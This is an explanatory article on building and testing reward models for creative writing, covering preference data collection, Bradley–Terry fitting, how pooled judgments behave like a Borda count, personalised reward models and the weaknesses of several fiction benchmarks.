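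Eight writers first edited 200 of these drafts and described the faults in their own words. The researchers grouped the descriptions into seven categories: cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. Then 18 writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 drafts, choosing a category for each edit. They scored each draft from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. They spent about seven minutes on each draft and earned $4 for it.

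In one draft, a father and daughter visit a restaurant "where the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The editor replaced this with "we have our father-daughter dinner", and later added that they had been coming for two years, since the mother's death. The editor removed a stock description but also invented a reason for the scene to matter. A reward model trained on the pair could learn to reward either change.

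In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained several reward models on 1,000 of the 1,282 pairs in a larger version of LAMP. Each pair supplied two scores and a comparison, with the edited version as the winner. The best model learned from both the scores and the comparisons. It was built on ModernBERT-Large, a model designed to analyse text, and outperformed their versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

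They tested the models on a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons from five sources, and the best one reached 74.3%. That figure is less impressive than it looks:

| Source of the pairs | Who decided the winner | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Award-winning authors' paragraphs and AI imitations | Nobody (researchers assumed the author's was better) | 99.8% |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI versions | Three experts | 80.6% |
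| LAMP test drafts and edits | Three professional writers | 72.6% |
| Award-winning authors' paragraphs and MFA students' imitations | Nobody (researchers assumed the author's was better) | 67.3% |
| Creative prompts from a public voting site | Visitors to the site | 51.0% |

The 74.3% is the plain average of the five accuracies. In the easiest set, a commercial AI detector also scored 100%, so a model can succeed there by recognising machine prose without judging quality. Over the three sets where people chose the winner, the average is about 68%. The benchmark counts every pair twice, once in each order, except for the public votes, so its 4,729 comparisons cover only 3,344 distinct pairs.

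The 51% on public votes is no better than chance. This may be another sign that experts and the public want different things, but public votes seem hard to predict in general, since none of the models tested reached 60%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried the reward model on new drafts. For each of 100 drafts, a model trained on LAMP produced 20 edited versions, and the reward model discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit, with three writers ranking each set. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft.

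The writers agreed with the reward model's ordering 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when the gap exceeded three points. The reward model is therefore much more useful for separating clearly different texts than for choosing between good ones.

### Whether the edited text is always better

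The before-and-after scores are weak evidence that edits help, because the editors graded their own work. Independent rankings are better evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional writers rank original drafts, automatic edits and human edits. The writers generally ranked the human edits first and the drafts last, so the assumption that edits improve a draft holds on average. But they only "largely" preferred the human edits, and training on LAMP counts every edited version as the winner, including any that other writers would have ranked lower.

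The reward model can't settle the question either, because it learned from data in which edited text always won. Its median score rose by about 0.2 with each expert edit when the researchers applied the edits one at a time, which shows only that it is sensitive to small changes. The small gap between the random edits and the drafts also suggests that imitating an editor isn't enough to improve a text reliably. A developer could have a second writer compare a sample of pairs without knowing which version was edited, then drop or reverse the pairs where the writer prefers the unedited version.

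A model also learns little about excellent writing from edits of mediocre drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their model had not fully learned to reward good human prose. They later added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. They based these scores on reputation and place of publication, not on readers' judgments of the individual paragraphs.

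### Signs of a bad collection

The most direct check is to show raters some of the same pairs again, days later and in the opposite order. If they often change their minds, the labels are unreliable. Suppose a rater repeats their choice on 75% of pairs. If each choice matches a stable preference with the same probability *p*, and errors are independent, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = .75, which gives *p* ≈ .85. Even a perfect model of this rater's taste would predict only about 85% of the recorded choices.

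Raters may also be favoring length if the longer text wins far more than half the time. *Rubric Curriculum RL* compared win rates for its longer and shorter stories and found no significant difference (z = −1.01, where a value beyond about ±2 would suggest a bias). A longer story can also be better because it has more in it, so a developer who finds that longer stories win more often should check pairs of similar length before concluding that the raters are biased.

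Some winners also do well only on a quick reading. A striking first line can make a good impression in 30 seconds, and so can smooth, familiar prose, because raters tend to prefer the familiar (typicality bias). A rater who stops early won't see a weak ending. A developer can check for such winners by having raters reread a sample of pairs in full, without time pressure, and counting how many original winners still win. The same people should judge at both speeds, because if MFA writers do the slow reading and general readers the fast one, a change of winner could come from their different tastes.

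## Fitting a reward model to the judgments

A preference pair records which of two stories a reader chose, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every new story the writer produces. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out much the same method in 1929 to rank players from tournament results.)

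### From choices to scores

Suppose every story has a strength, which is a positive number, and a reader's chance of choosing story *a* over story *b* is *a*'s share of their combined strength. A story of strength 7 then beats a story of strength 3 in 70% of comparisons. A neural network can output negative numbers too, so we write each strength as exp(r), where r is the story's score and can be any number:

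P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives the usual form:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two stories with equal scores each win half the time. We can also use the formula to calculate the difference in scores from the win rate. If 70% of readers choose *a* over *b*, then r(a) − r(b) = ln(0.7 / 0.3), which is about 0.85.

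Only the difference between two scores appears in the formula, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the predictions. A score of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean that a story is good. Readers also usually compare texts written for the same prompt, so the data doesn't connect the scores of stories about a lost key to the scores of poems about a goldfish. This is one reason to judge a draft's score against those of other drafts for the same prompt, as Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in *RLMR* to train a creative-writing model at Tencent.

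The formula makes a strong assumption about how choices fit together. If *a* beats *b* 70% of the time and *b* beats *c* 70% of the time, *a* has to beat *c* about 84% of the time. Real readers' choices may not fit this pattern. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a majority can prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, even if every individual is consistent, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

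### Training the model that gives the scores

Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model. As a language model processes a text, it summarises the text so far in a long list of numbers, which it normally turns into probabilities for the next token. To get a score instead, developers add a layer that multiplies each number in the final list by a weight and adds up the results. Fein and colleagues did this with several small models, then trained all the weights on 43,827 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts. Liao and colleagues used a much larger model and 200,000 human-labelled pairs.

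Both projects minimise the same training loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen text preferred to rejected text)

If the reward model scores the chosen story 0.85 higher than the other, the loss is about 0.36. If it scores the chosen story 0.85 lower, the loss is about 1.2, and training makes a larger change to the weights to raise the chosen story's score and lower the other's.

When readers disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest at a moderate gap between the two scores. Suppose many readers compare the same two stories and split 70 to 30. The average loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.61 if the majority's choice scores 0.85 higher, and 0.95 if it scores 3 higher. Most pairs have only one recorded verdict, so the reward model has to infer the right gap from how readers judged similar texts.

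A 70% preference for *a* over *b* can arise in two ways. Every reader may lean slightly towards *a* and choose it 70% of the time, or 70% of readers may firmly prefer *a* while 30% firmly prefer *b*. The Bradley–Terry model produces the same reward gap of 0.85 in both cases, although a developer might want to treat them differently.

### Three stories and three kinds of reader

The following example is invented. A prompt has three stories, one safe, one experimental and one lyrical, and the readers rank them like this:

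| Share of readers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Experimental | Safe | Lyrical |
| 40% | Lyrical | Safe | Experimental |
| 10% | Safe | Experimental | Lyrical |
| 10% | Safe | Lyrical | Experimental |

The safe story beats the experimental one 60 to 40, because it is preferred both by the readers who like the lyrical story best and by the 20% who put the safe story first. It beats the lyrical story by the same margin, and the other two tie. The Bradley–Terry model fits these results exactly if the experimental and lyrical stories have equal scores and the safe story's score is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher. The safe story therefore gets the highest score, even though only 20% of readers like it best.

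In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this result. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model doesn't see, such as the rater's identity or the criterion behind a choice. For example, the annotators for Liao and colleagues weighed quality, adherence to the request, style and experience, but recorded only a single winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when hidden context varies, the fitted scores rank texts by their Borda count.

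The Borda count is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. In our example, the safe story averages 1.2 points per reader and the others 0.9 each. Dividing by two gives each story's average win rate against the other two, 60% for the safe story and 45% for each of the others.

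The theorem holds because, at the best fit, each story's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its real one. If the predicted average were too low, raising the story's score would reduce the loss. A higher score also always means a higher predicted win rate against the same pool, so the scores must rank the stories in the same order as their real win rates.

The theorem requires unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up. The model must be able to give each text any score, regardless of the others' scores. The proof also adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit. Real projects meet these conditions only roughly. Fein and colleagues, for instance, kept a pair only if the votes for the two stories differed by at least 25% and the more popular story was also the newer one.

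A real reward model also can't set each text's score independently, because the same weights score every text. Halpern and colleagues show that when developers train only the final scoring layer, the fitted model can score text A above text B even though every annotator preferred B. They use this case because it is easy to analyse, but developers train all the weights in many reward models. The Borda count is therefore a good guide to what pooling tends to do, but it doesn't describe any particular model exactly.

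### When a bold story wins

The rule doesn't always favour the safe story. Suppose instead that 60% of readers rank the stories experimental, safe, lyrical, and 40% rank them safe, lyrical, experimental. The experimental story wins both of its comparisons 60 to 40. But the safe story has a higher average win rate (70% against 60%) because everyone prefers it to the lyrical story. The safe story still gets the top score, and the fitted model would predict that about 58% of readers prefer it to the experimental story, when only 40% do. If more than two-thirds of readers rank the experimental story first, it gets the top score.

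The result also depends on how developers prepare the labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce the judgments of each pair to a majority verdict before fitting. This in effect ranks texts by the number of comparisons they win, so the experimental story would come first in this second example.

Near-copies in the pool can also change the scores. If the pool held four almost identical versions of the experimental story instead of one, they would score higher than the safe story, even though no reader had changed their mind. A language model could easily produce such a pool, because its drafts tend to cluster around a few ideas. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to texts with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

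Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. The 60% who love the experimental story could put it on top by claiming to prefer the lyrical story to the safe one. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users of a public voting site might.

### The case for the safe story

In the first example, the safe story may be the right choice if a developer has to give one story to a reader they know nothing about. That reader has a 60% chance of preferring it in a comparison with either alternative, and nobody likes it least. The experimental story is the favourite of 40% of readers, but half of all readers put it last.

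Other reasonable rules also put the safe story first. It wins every head-to-head contest, so it leads a ranking by contests won. It also comes first under Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the writing model directly on predicted comparisons without giving each story a score. Of the rules mentioned here, only counting first choices would favour the experimental and lyrical stories.

All these rules leave out how strongly readers feel. Suppose the fans of the experimental and lyrical stories rate their favourite 10, the safe story 5 and the remaining one 2, while the other readers rate their first, second and third choices 7, 6 and 4. The safe story then averages 5.4 and the other two 5.8. If the fans rated the safe story 8 instead, it would win easily. Each reader's ranking is the same in both cases, so comparisons can't distinguish between the two cases.

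Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons alone. Bradley–Terry scores do give the right order if readers' individual differences behave like random noise of the same kind for every text, which is unlikely when one story divides readers much more than another. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer could instead prefer broad approval on principle, and choose a story that everyone likes moderately over one that half love and half dislike.

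A safe story is a sensible default when writing for a single unknown reader. That default is harder to justify for a language model, which writes for the same people repeatedly and can learn what they like. Reinforcement learning can also lead the model to write almost only safe stories, even when they score just modestly higher than the alternatives.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Instead of one score per text, a reward model can predict a range of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each text an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far scores spread around the average:

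P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Wider spreads bring the predicted probability closer to 50%.

One test of the method used comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, but the training data didn't record which criterion applied to each pair. When the model was trained on one kind of pair at a time, the text accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. The figure was only 53% for the combined data, which indicated that the judgments also depended on information missing from the data.

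They also tried ranking answers by the low end of each answer's predicted score range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, preferred it 13% of the time when they ranked answers this way.

In fiction, the same caution would lower the scores of stories that divide readers. A developer who wanted bolder work could rank stories by the high end of the range instead. But careless answers also widen the range, so this might reward stories whose raters weren't paying attention.

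Comparisons alone may not reveal the spread. In the three-story example, a model that gives all three stories the same spread can fit the results of 60–40, 60–40 and 50–50 perfectly, so fitting them doesn't require a wider spread for the experimental story. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this general problem by adding coarse quality labels to the comparisons.

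Developers could also ask each reader for more than one comparison. In the example, 40% of readers prefer the experimental story to the safe one, and all of them prefer the safe story to the lyrical one. If readers shared one taste and only wavered at random, 24% would give that pair of answers (0.4 × 0.6). The difference shows that readers fall into distinct groups. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of tastes in a population, under certain assumptions about its structure.

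Some newer models predict a distribution of scores with several peaks, which suits a story that readers tend to love or hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this by assigning a probability to each point on a rating scale. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compared its predictions with repeated human ratings and found several peaks more often where people disagreed more. But disagreement is hard to predict from a text. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), predicted variation correlated only moderately with actual variation, and the models often underestimated disagreement on items that split people into opposing groups.

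### Separate models for groups of readers

A developer can also divide readers into groups and fit a reward model to each group. *The Reader is the Metric* grouped readers using only their choices. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each reader, measured how much weight it put on each feature of the text, and sorted the readers into two clusters by those weights. One cluster contained mostly general readers, while critics and other experts mostly fell into the other. Literature students were spread across both.

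When a developer pools judgments from such groups, the result depends on whom they recruited. In one comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues, MFA-trained readers had an estimated 32% chance of choosing GPT-4o's imitation of an author's style over a human one, against 52.5% for general readers. An even mix of the two groups would choose the imitation about 42% of the time, so a reward model fitted to their pooled judgments would favour the human text. With nine general readers for every expert, the share would rise to slightly more than half, and the model would favour the imitation.

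Separate models need more data, since each one learns from only part of it. Developers also have to decide how to use the results. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still settle on a single target. In the three-story example, a rule that protects the least satisfied group would select the safe story again, because each of the others is some group's least favourite.

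Halpern and colleagues describe how to avoid this by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match those of the whole population. A system can then pick one of the models at random for each request. In the example, readers would get the experimental story 40% of the time, the lyrical story 40% and the safe story 20%. A reader's chance of getting their favourite would rise from 20% to 36%, but their chance of getting their least favourite would rise from zero to 40%. Showing all three stories would let everyone find their favourite, but they would have more to read.

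### Personal reward models

Each reader could also have a reward model of their own. Spangher and colleagues leave personal preference out of their analysis, grouping it with noise. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to model it directly in *LiteraryTaste*. They paid each of 60 people $100 to compare 100 pairs of snippets of about 150 words, drawn from old and modern fiction, Reddit stories, poetry and some AI-generated text. Three people judged each set of pairs, and their agreement averaged a kappa of .14, ranging from −.02 to .38 across the sets.

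For each person, the researchers trained a version of ModernBERT-Large on 90 of that person's choices and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until every choice had been tested. Accuracy averaged 75.8%. A model trained on majority verdicts predicted new majority verdicts 67.7% of the time. Personal models trained on only 15 choices still reached about 70%. A general language model given five of a person's choices as examples reached only 55–56%.

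These accuracies are probably too high, because the researchers measured test accuracy after each of ten passes through the training data and kept the best result. If they did this separately for each test of ten choices, pure guessing would average about 74%, assuming the guesses after each pass were independent. Successive passes produce similar predictions, so the real inflation should be smaller, but the published figures don't show by how much. The majority-verdict model's accuracy is inflated less because its tests had about 200 pairs, on which guessing would reach only about 55%. That model also had the different task of predicting a group's verdict rather than one person's.

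Some of the personal signal is probably real. Accuracy kept rising with more training examples, and simpler predictors that didn't use this kind of selection also beat the language model with five examples. Survey answers about reading habits and favourite genres were less useful, and adding them didn't necessarily improve on a model trained only on a person's choices.

Most readers won't judge 90 pairs, so many methods share what they learn across people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a small number of shared scoring functions and gives each reader a personal set of weights:

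r(reader, text) = w₁V₁(text) + w₂V₂(text) + … + w_K V_K(text)

Each V scores the text differently, and a reader's weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose one function rewards formal experiment and another rewards lyricism, and a story scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second. A reader with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give it 1.6, while a reader with the opposite weights would give it 0.4. Training fits the functions and everyone's weights together, with the same loss as before. A new reader needs to make only enough comparisons to estimate a few weights, and some methods, such as the PReF system described in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), select which comparisons the reader makes.

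This only works if the original readers differ in useful ways. If everyone who likes formal experiment also likes lyricism to the same degree, the data can't separate the two. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when differences between users are enough to find the right recommendation for each. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns shared directions of preference without knowing who gave which judgment, then adapts to a new user with a few questions. It does this for control tasks, not text.

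There is some evidence that readers like personalised stories. *PREFINE* (2025) builds a rubric for each user from their ratings and comments, and uses it to write stories for them. Participants consistently rated these stories higher than stories from the other methods tested. However, the study used only four premises, and only one person rated each story.

Inconsistent judgments also affect personal models more. When many people judge the same stories, their careless or changeable answers partly cancel out, but a model fitted to one person's fifteen choices may learn what that person felt like reading that afternoon. Even an accurate personal model might keep giving a reader the kind of story they already liked, and some researchers have called for limits on personalisation for this reason.

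## Testing whether the reward model has learned taste

A reward model can fit its training pairs closely and still do badly on new stories. Developers therefore test it on judgments they held back from training. The model's accuracy is the percentage of these pairs in which it gives the chosen text the higher score.

Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The highest possible accuracy depends on how often readers agree, because no model can predict a choice that varies from one reader to the next. Suppose two readers agree on 70% of pairs, roughly as the MFA writers did in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. If readers split in the same proportion on every pair, that split is about 82 to 18, and a perfect model would predict an individual's choice 82% of the time. If readers are instead unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 70% of the time, but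 a perfect model would be right only 70% of the time.

The general readers in that study agreed about 54% of the time, so the same calculation gives a ceiling between 54% and 64%. An accuracy of 60% could therefore be close to the highest possible on one set of judgments and poor on another. The ceiling rises if each label records the majority choice of several readers, or if researchers discard pairs on which the readers disagreed.

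### Polished texts in two languages

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li et al., 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 preference pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which cover eight genres, including fiction, poetry and scripts but also functional documents such as meeting minutes. An automated filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious errors or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

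The tests covered language models used as judges and two kinds of reward model. Standard reward models give each text a single score, while generative reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict.

| Kind of model | Number tested | Average accuracy, both languages | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% (English) |
| Model judges | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% (English) |
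| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 81.8% (English) |

Ying and colleagues report 81.8% accuracy for generative reward models, but only one model reached it, and only in English; it scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, no better than the best standard model. The discussion section also puts the best bilingual reward model at 62.5%, which doesn't match the paper's table, so the top result needs an independent check.

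The average for standard models has problems too. One of the four was built to score mathematics, so there was little reason to expect it to have learned taste. In the published table, its English scores match those of a much larger general-purpose model in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. Without those two models' results, the average rises to 54.7%. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, so the standard model that scored 62.6% had clearly learned something about these preferences.

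Scores vary widely by genre. In Chinese poetry, one standard model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%. But nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests it has only about 11 pairs. The two models would then have got 2 and 9 right, and a model that guessed would score at least that far from half, in either direction, about one time in fifteen.

In English scriptwriting, 13 of the 14 model judges scored below 50%, while none did in English poetry. The judges may share a preference for something in scripts that the annotators disliked. But the genre has only about 23 pairs, and all the judges saw the same ones, so a few odd pairs could have caused this.

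The texts are also only loosely matched for length. The chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. A model that favors longer texts could score higher as a result.

### Whether writing out reasons helps

Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative quality may require a model to reason before it decides. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the generative models also differ from the standard ones in their starting models and training data. Two generative models of the same size both write out reasons, yet one scored 56.8% in English and the other 81.8%. Reasoning didn't help the model judges either. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 48.1% in English. The best judge was Doubao-1.5-Pro, an ordinary model from ByteDance, the company behind the benchmark.

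A cleaner test is to train the same starting model on the same pairs, with and without reasons. Fein and colleagues did this for *LitBench*, training on 43,827 Reddit pairs and testing on 2,480 newer ones. A generative reward model that wrote only "A" or "B" reached 78% accuracy, the same as their best Bradley–Terry model. When the generative model had to write out reasons first, its accuracy fell to 72%.

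This is evidence against reasoning as a general remedy, but not conclusive evidence. The model learned to write reasons by imitating GPT-4.1, and those may not be the reasons behind Reddit readers' preferences. The version with reasons also improved steadily with model size, to about 74%, while the version without them hardly improved, so writing reasons might no longer hurt performance in larger models.

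### What the Reddit votes taught the models

The best untrained judge on *LitBench* was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 73%. The trained models scored five points higher with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much of that lead came from how Fein and colleagues prepared the pairs.

An older story has had longer to collect votes, which is why they required the more popular story to be the newer one. When they ignored posting time, a small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs levelled off at 65%. They also found that the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs, and discarded pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer. Without this step, a model trained on 1.03 million pairs levelled off at 70% and usually chose the longer story. The smaller filtered set did better than both. (The test pairs had gone through the same filters, so part of the advantage comes from training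 on data that resembles the test.)

To find out which stories attract votes, Fein and colleagues built a simple predictor that used 32 automatically discovered features and reached 61.2% accuracy. Witty or darkly funny dialogue and self-reference predicted more votes. Long explanations of an invented world and first-person narration fixed on the narrator's perspective predicted fewer. These preferences are recognisably about writing, though the editors of a literary magazine might not share them.

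Fein and colleagues also tested the reward model on stories written by language models, which it will eventually have to judge. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. Online readers then compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt and preferred the highest-ranked one 56.4% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's preferences were no better than chance on this task. General readers agree so little that even a perfect model might not have done much better than 56.4%, although that figure looks disappointing because the best and worst of 64 stories ought to be fairly easy to tell apart.

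### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Standard reward models trained on general chatbot preferences or mathematics averaged 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench. Other standard reward models reached 78% on LitBench, but they had been trained on tens of thousands of votes from the forum that supplied the test.

Model judges, which nobody trained for either benchmark, scored higher on LitBench than on WritingPreferenceBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench but only 49% in English and 52% in Chinese on WritingPreferenceBench. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70% on LitBench, compared with 57% in English and 44% in Chinese. Training can't explain these gaps, so the tests themselves must differ in some way.

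The matching is one likely reason. Amateurs wrote the *LitBench* stories, which probably vary a good deal in quality, and Fein and colleagues left out pairs with similar vote totals. Capable language models wrote the texts in WritingPreferenceBench, and a filter removed the obvious failures.

The labels also measure different things. The annotators for *WritingPreferenceBench* followed a scale that marks down competent but predictable writing, which model judges may favor. The *LitBench* labels come from Reddit voters, who had no scale, and for some model families Fein and colleagues could choose instructions telling the judge to predict upvotes. The *LitBench* stories were also already on the web, so the pretraining data of some newer judges may include them.

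We can't tell how much each difference contributes without running the same models on both benchmarks and changing one thing at a time. But the *LitBench* models seem to have learned a narrow taste. Fein and colleagues tested their best one on the benchmark Chakrabarty and colleagues had used for their reward model built from expert edits. It scored 47.8% on drafts paired with their edited versions, 47.2% on *New Yorker* stories paired with AI versions, and 50.2% on award-winning authors' paragraphs paired with AI imitations. It beat chance mainly on the same authors' paragraphs paired with MFA students' imitations, where it scored 66.8%. Those were the only pairs in which people wrote both texts.

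### One good story among four

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) made the test harder in *StoryAlign*. Each of the 1,133 items in their benchmark, StoryRMB, has one chosen story and three rejected ones. The model has to score the chosen story above all three others, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

GPT-4o did best among existing models, at 66.3%. Two widely used reward models from the Skywork series scored 31–33%. If we extend the Bradley–Terry formula to four stories and assume that the rejected ones are equally strong, a score of 33% corresponds to about 59% on pairs, and 66.3% to about 86%. Several reward models did worse than guessing. One scored 14.9%, which is far too low to be chance, so it consistently preferred the wrong stories. The reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues built from expert edits scored 24%, so it transferred to this benchmark as badly as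 the *LitBench* model did to theirs.

Xia and colleagues then trained their own models, called StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs:

- About 6,000 pairs contain two human stories from the Chinese website Douban, with the more widely read one as the winner.
- About 30,000 set a human story against a copy that a language model had deliberately damaged, for instance by changing only the ending.
- About 10,000 contain two machine-written continuations of a story. The writer of the winning one had seen how the human author continued.
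- In the rest, more than half of the total, a language model wrote both stories and another chose the winner.

The third method was a response to a failed experiment. When Xia and colleagues paired human stories directly with machine-written ones, the reward model quickly learned to tell them apart but then performed poorly, presumably because it had found surface differences that made the task too easy.

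The version of StoryReward built on Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 75%, but the version built on Llama 3.1 reached only 61.4%, below GPT-4o. Both figures partly measure agreement with other language models. Four language models scored and ranked most of the benchmark's stories. People then checked the results, or ranked the stories themselves if the models disagreed strongly. StoryReward was also trained on language models' judgments, and GPT-4o had written some of the stories that it judged.

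A second test is more convincing because people did all the ranking. A language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and annotators ranked them without seeing any model's scores. When StoryReward and another reward model each picked a story, StoryReward's pick was worse in fewer than 30% of cases.

Xia and colleagues also found that existing reward models did much worse when the chosen story was by a person and the rejected ones were by language models. Training a language model with such a reward model could push its writing away from human prose.

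### Surface features that models overvalue

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and model judges overvalue five surface features of answers to chatbot queries: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness.

The researchers used a counterfactual test, which changes one feature and keeps the rest of the text as similar as possible. A language model first rewrote an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs.

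Reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked them nearly as much, so a strong preference is not necessarily a mistake. Model judges were especially biased toward flattery, choosing the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people chose it in about half.

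Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with the models' choices (+0.36). The training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two training answers used a list, annotators had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time, and a model can turn a moderate tendency like this into a rule.

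To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and rewrote only the losing answer to include it. This gave the models many examples in which an answer with the feature, such as jargon, lost. After training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, the models disagreed with people 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

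The improvement came mostly from jargon (17 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 31) and vagueness (23 points, 9 to 36). The 3-point improvement for length could easily be noise. Disagreement rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists, which may also be noise, though Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute it to overcorrection. The vagueness result depends on the researchers' own judgments because the questions required expert knowledge.

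None of this work used fiction, where the likely biases are different. A developer could take a plain scene, have a model add ornate similes or a closing reflection on its meaning, and check whether the reward model scores the new version higher even when readers don't think it's better. Correcting such a bias would take more care than it does for chatbot answers, because an ornate simile sometimes improves a story, while jargon rarely improves an answer about exercise. If the ornate version lost in every added training pair, the reward model would learn to penalize ornament even where it helps. Readers should therefore choose the winners of at least some of the added pairs.

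### Five checks before training the writer

A single accuracy figure can conceal most of these problems. A developer can look for them separately before using the reward model in training:

- **Length-matched pairs.** Test the model on pairs of nearly equal length, then on pairs where the winner is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A model that gets 90% when the winner is longer and 40% when it is shorter has mostly learned to count words, even though its average of 65% looks respectable.
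- **Swapped order.** Show each pair twice, with the texts in opposite positions. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains generative reward models with human critiques, does this for all 2,480 *LitBench* pairs and averages the two accuracies. It is also worth counting how often the verdict changes, because a model that always picks the first text averages exactly 50% and looks as if it were merely guessing. Standard reward models score each text alone, so they can't fail this check.
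- **Scrambled copies.** Shuffle the paragraphs of a story with an ordinary plot and score both versions. If the scores are nearly the same, the model is responding to vocabulary and sentences and ignoring how the story develops. Some model judges fail even this.
- **Unseen genres.** Leave a whole genre out of training and test on it. A fall to about 50% means that what the model learned doesn't carry over, and a score well below 50% means that it is applying one genre's habits where readers dislike them. The test needs several hundred pairs, since even with 400 the margin of error is about 5 points either way.
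- **Unseen groups of readers.** Test the model on the choices of people unlike those who supplied its training data, such as MFA writers if it learned from Reddit votes. Accuracy may fall simply because the groups have different tastes, so both groups should judge some of the same pairs. If they mostly agree with each other and the model still does much worse on the new group, it has learned something peculiar to its training data.

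## Choosing what else to put in the reward

A reward model that does well on these checks will still overrate some stories, and it may miss an obvious fault such as a broken word limit. Developers therefore supplement or replace its score with other signals. They can check the user's constraints, grade against a rubric, have a model write a critique of the story before judging it, or check the story for features of a good reference answer. Each method gives every story a score, so this section first explains how training uses the scores.

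### From four scores to an update

Most of the projects below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024 for work on mathematics, or a close variant. The writer produces a group of stories for one prompt, each story gets a reward, and training converts the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

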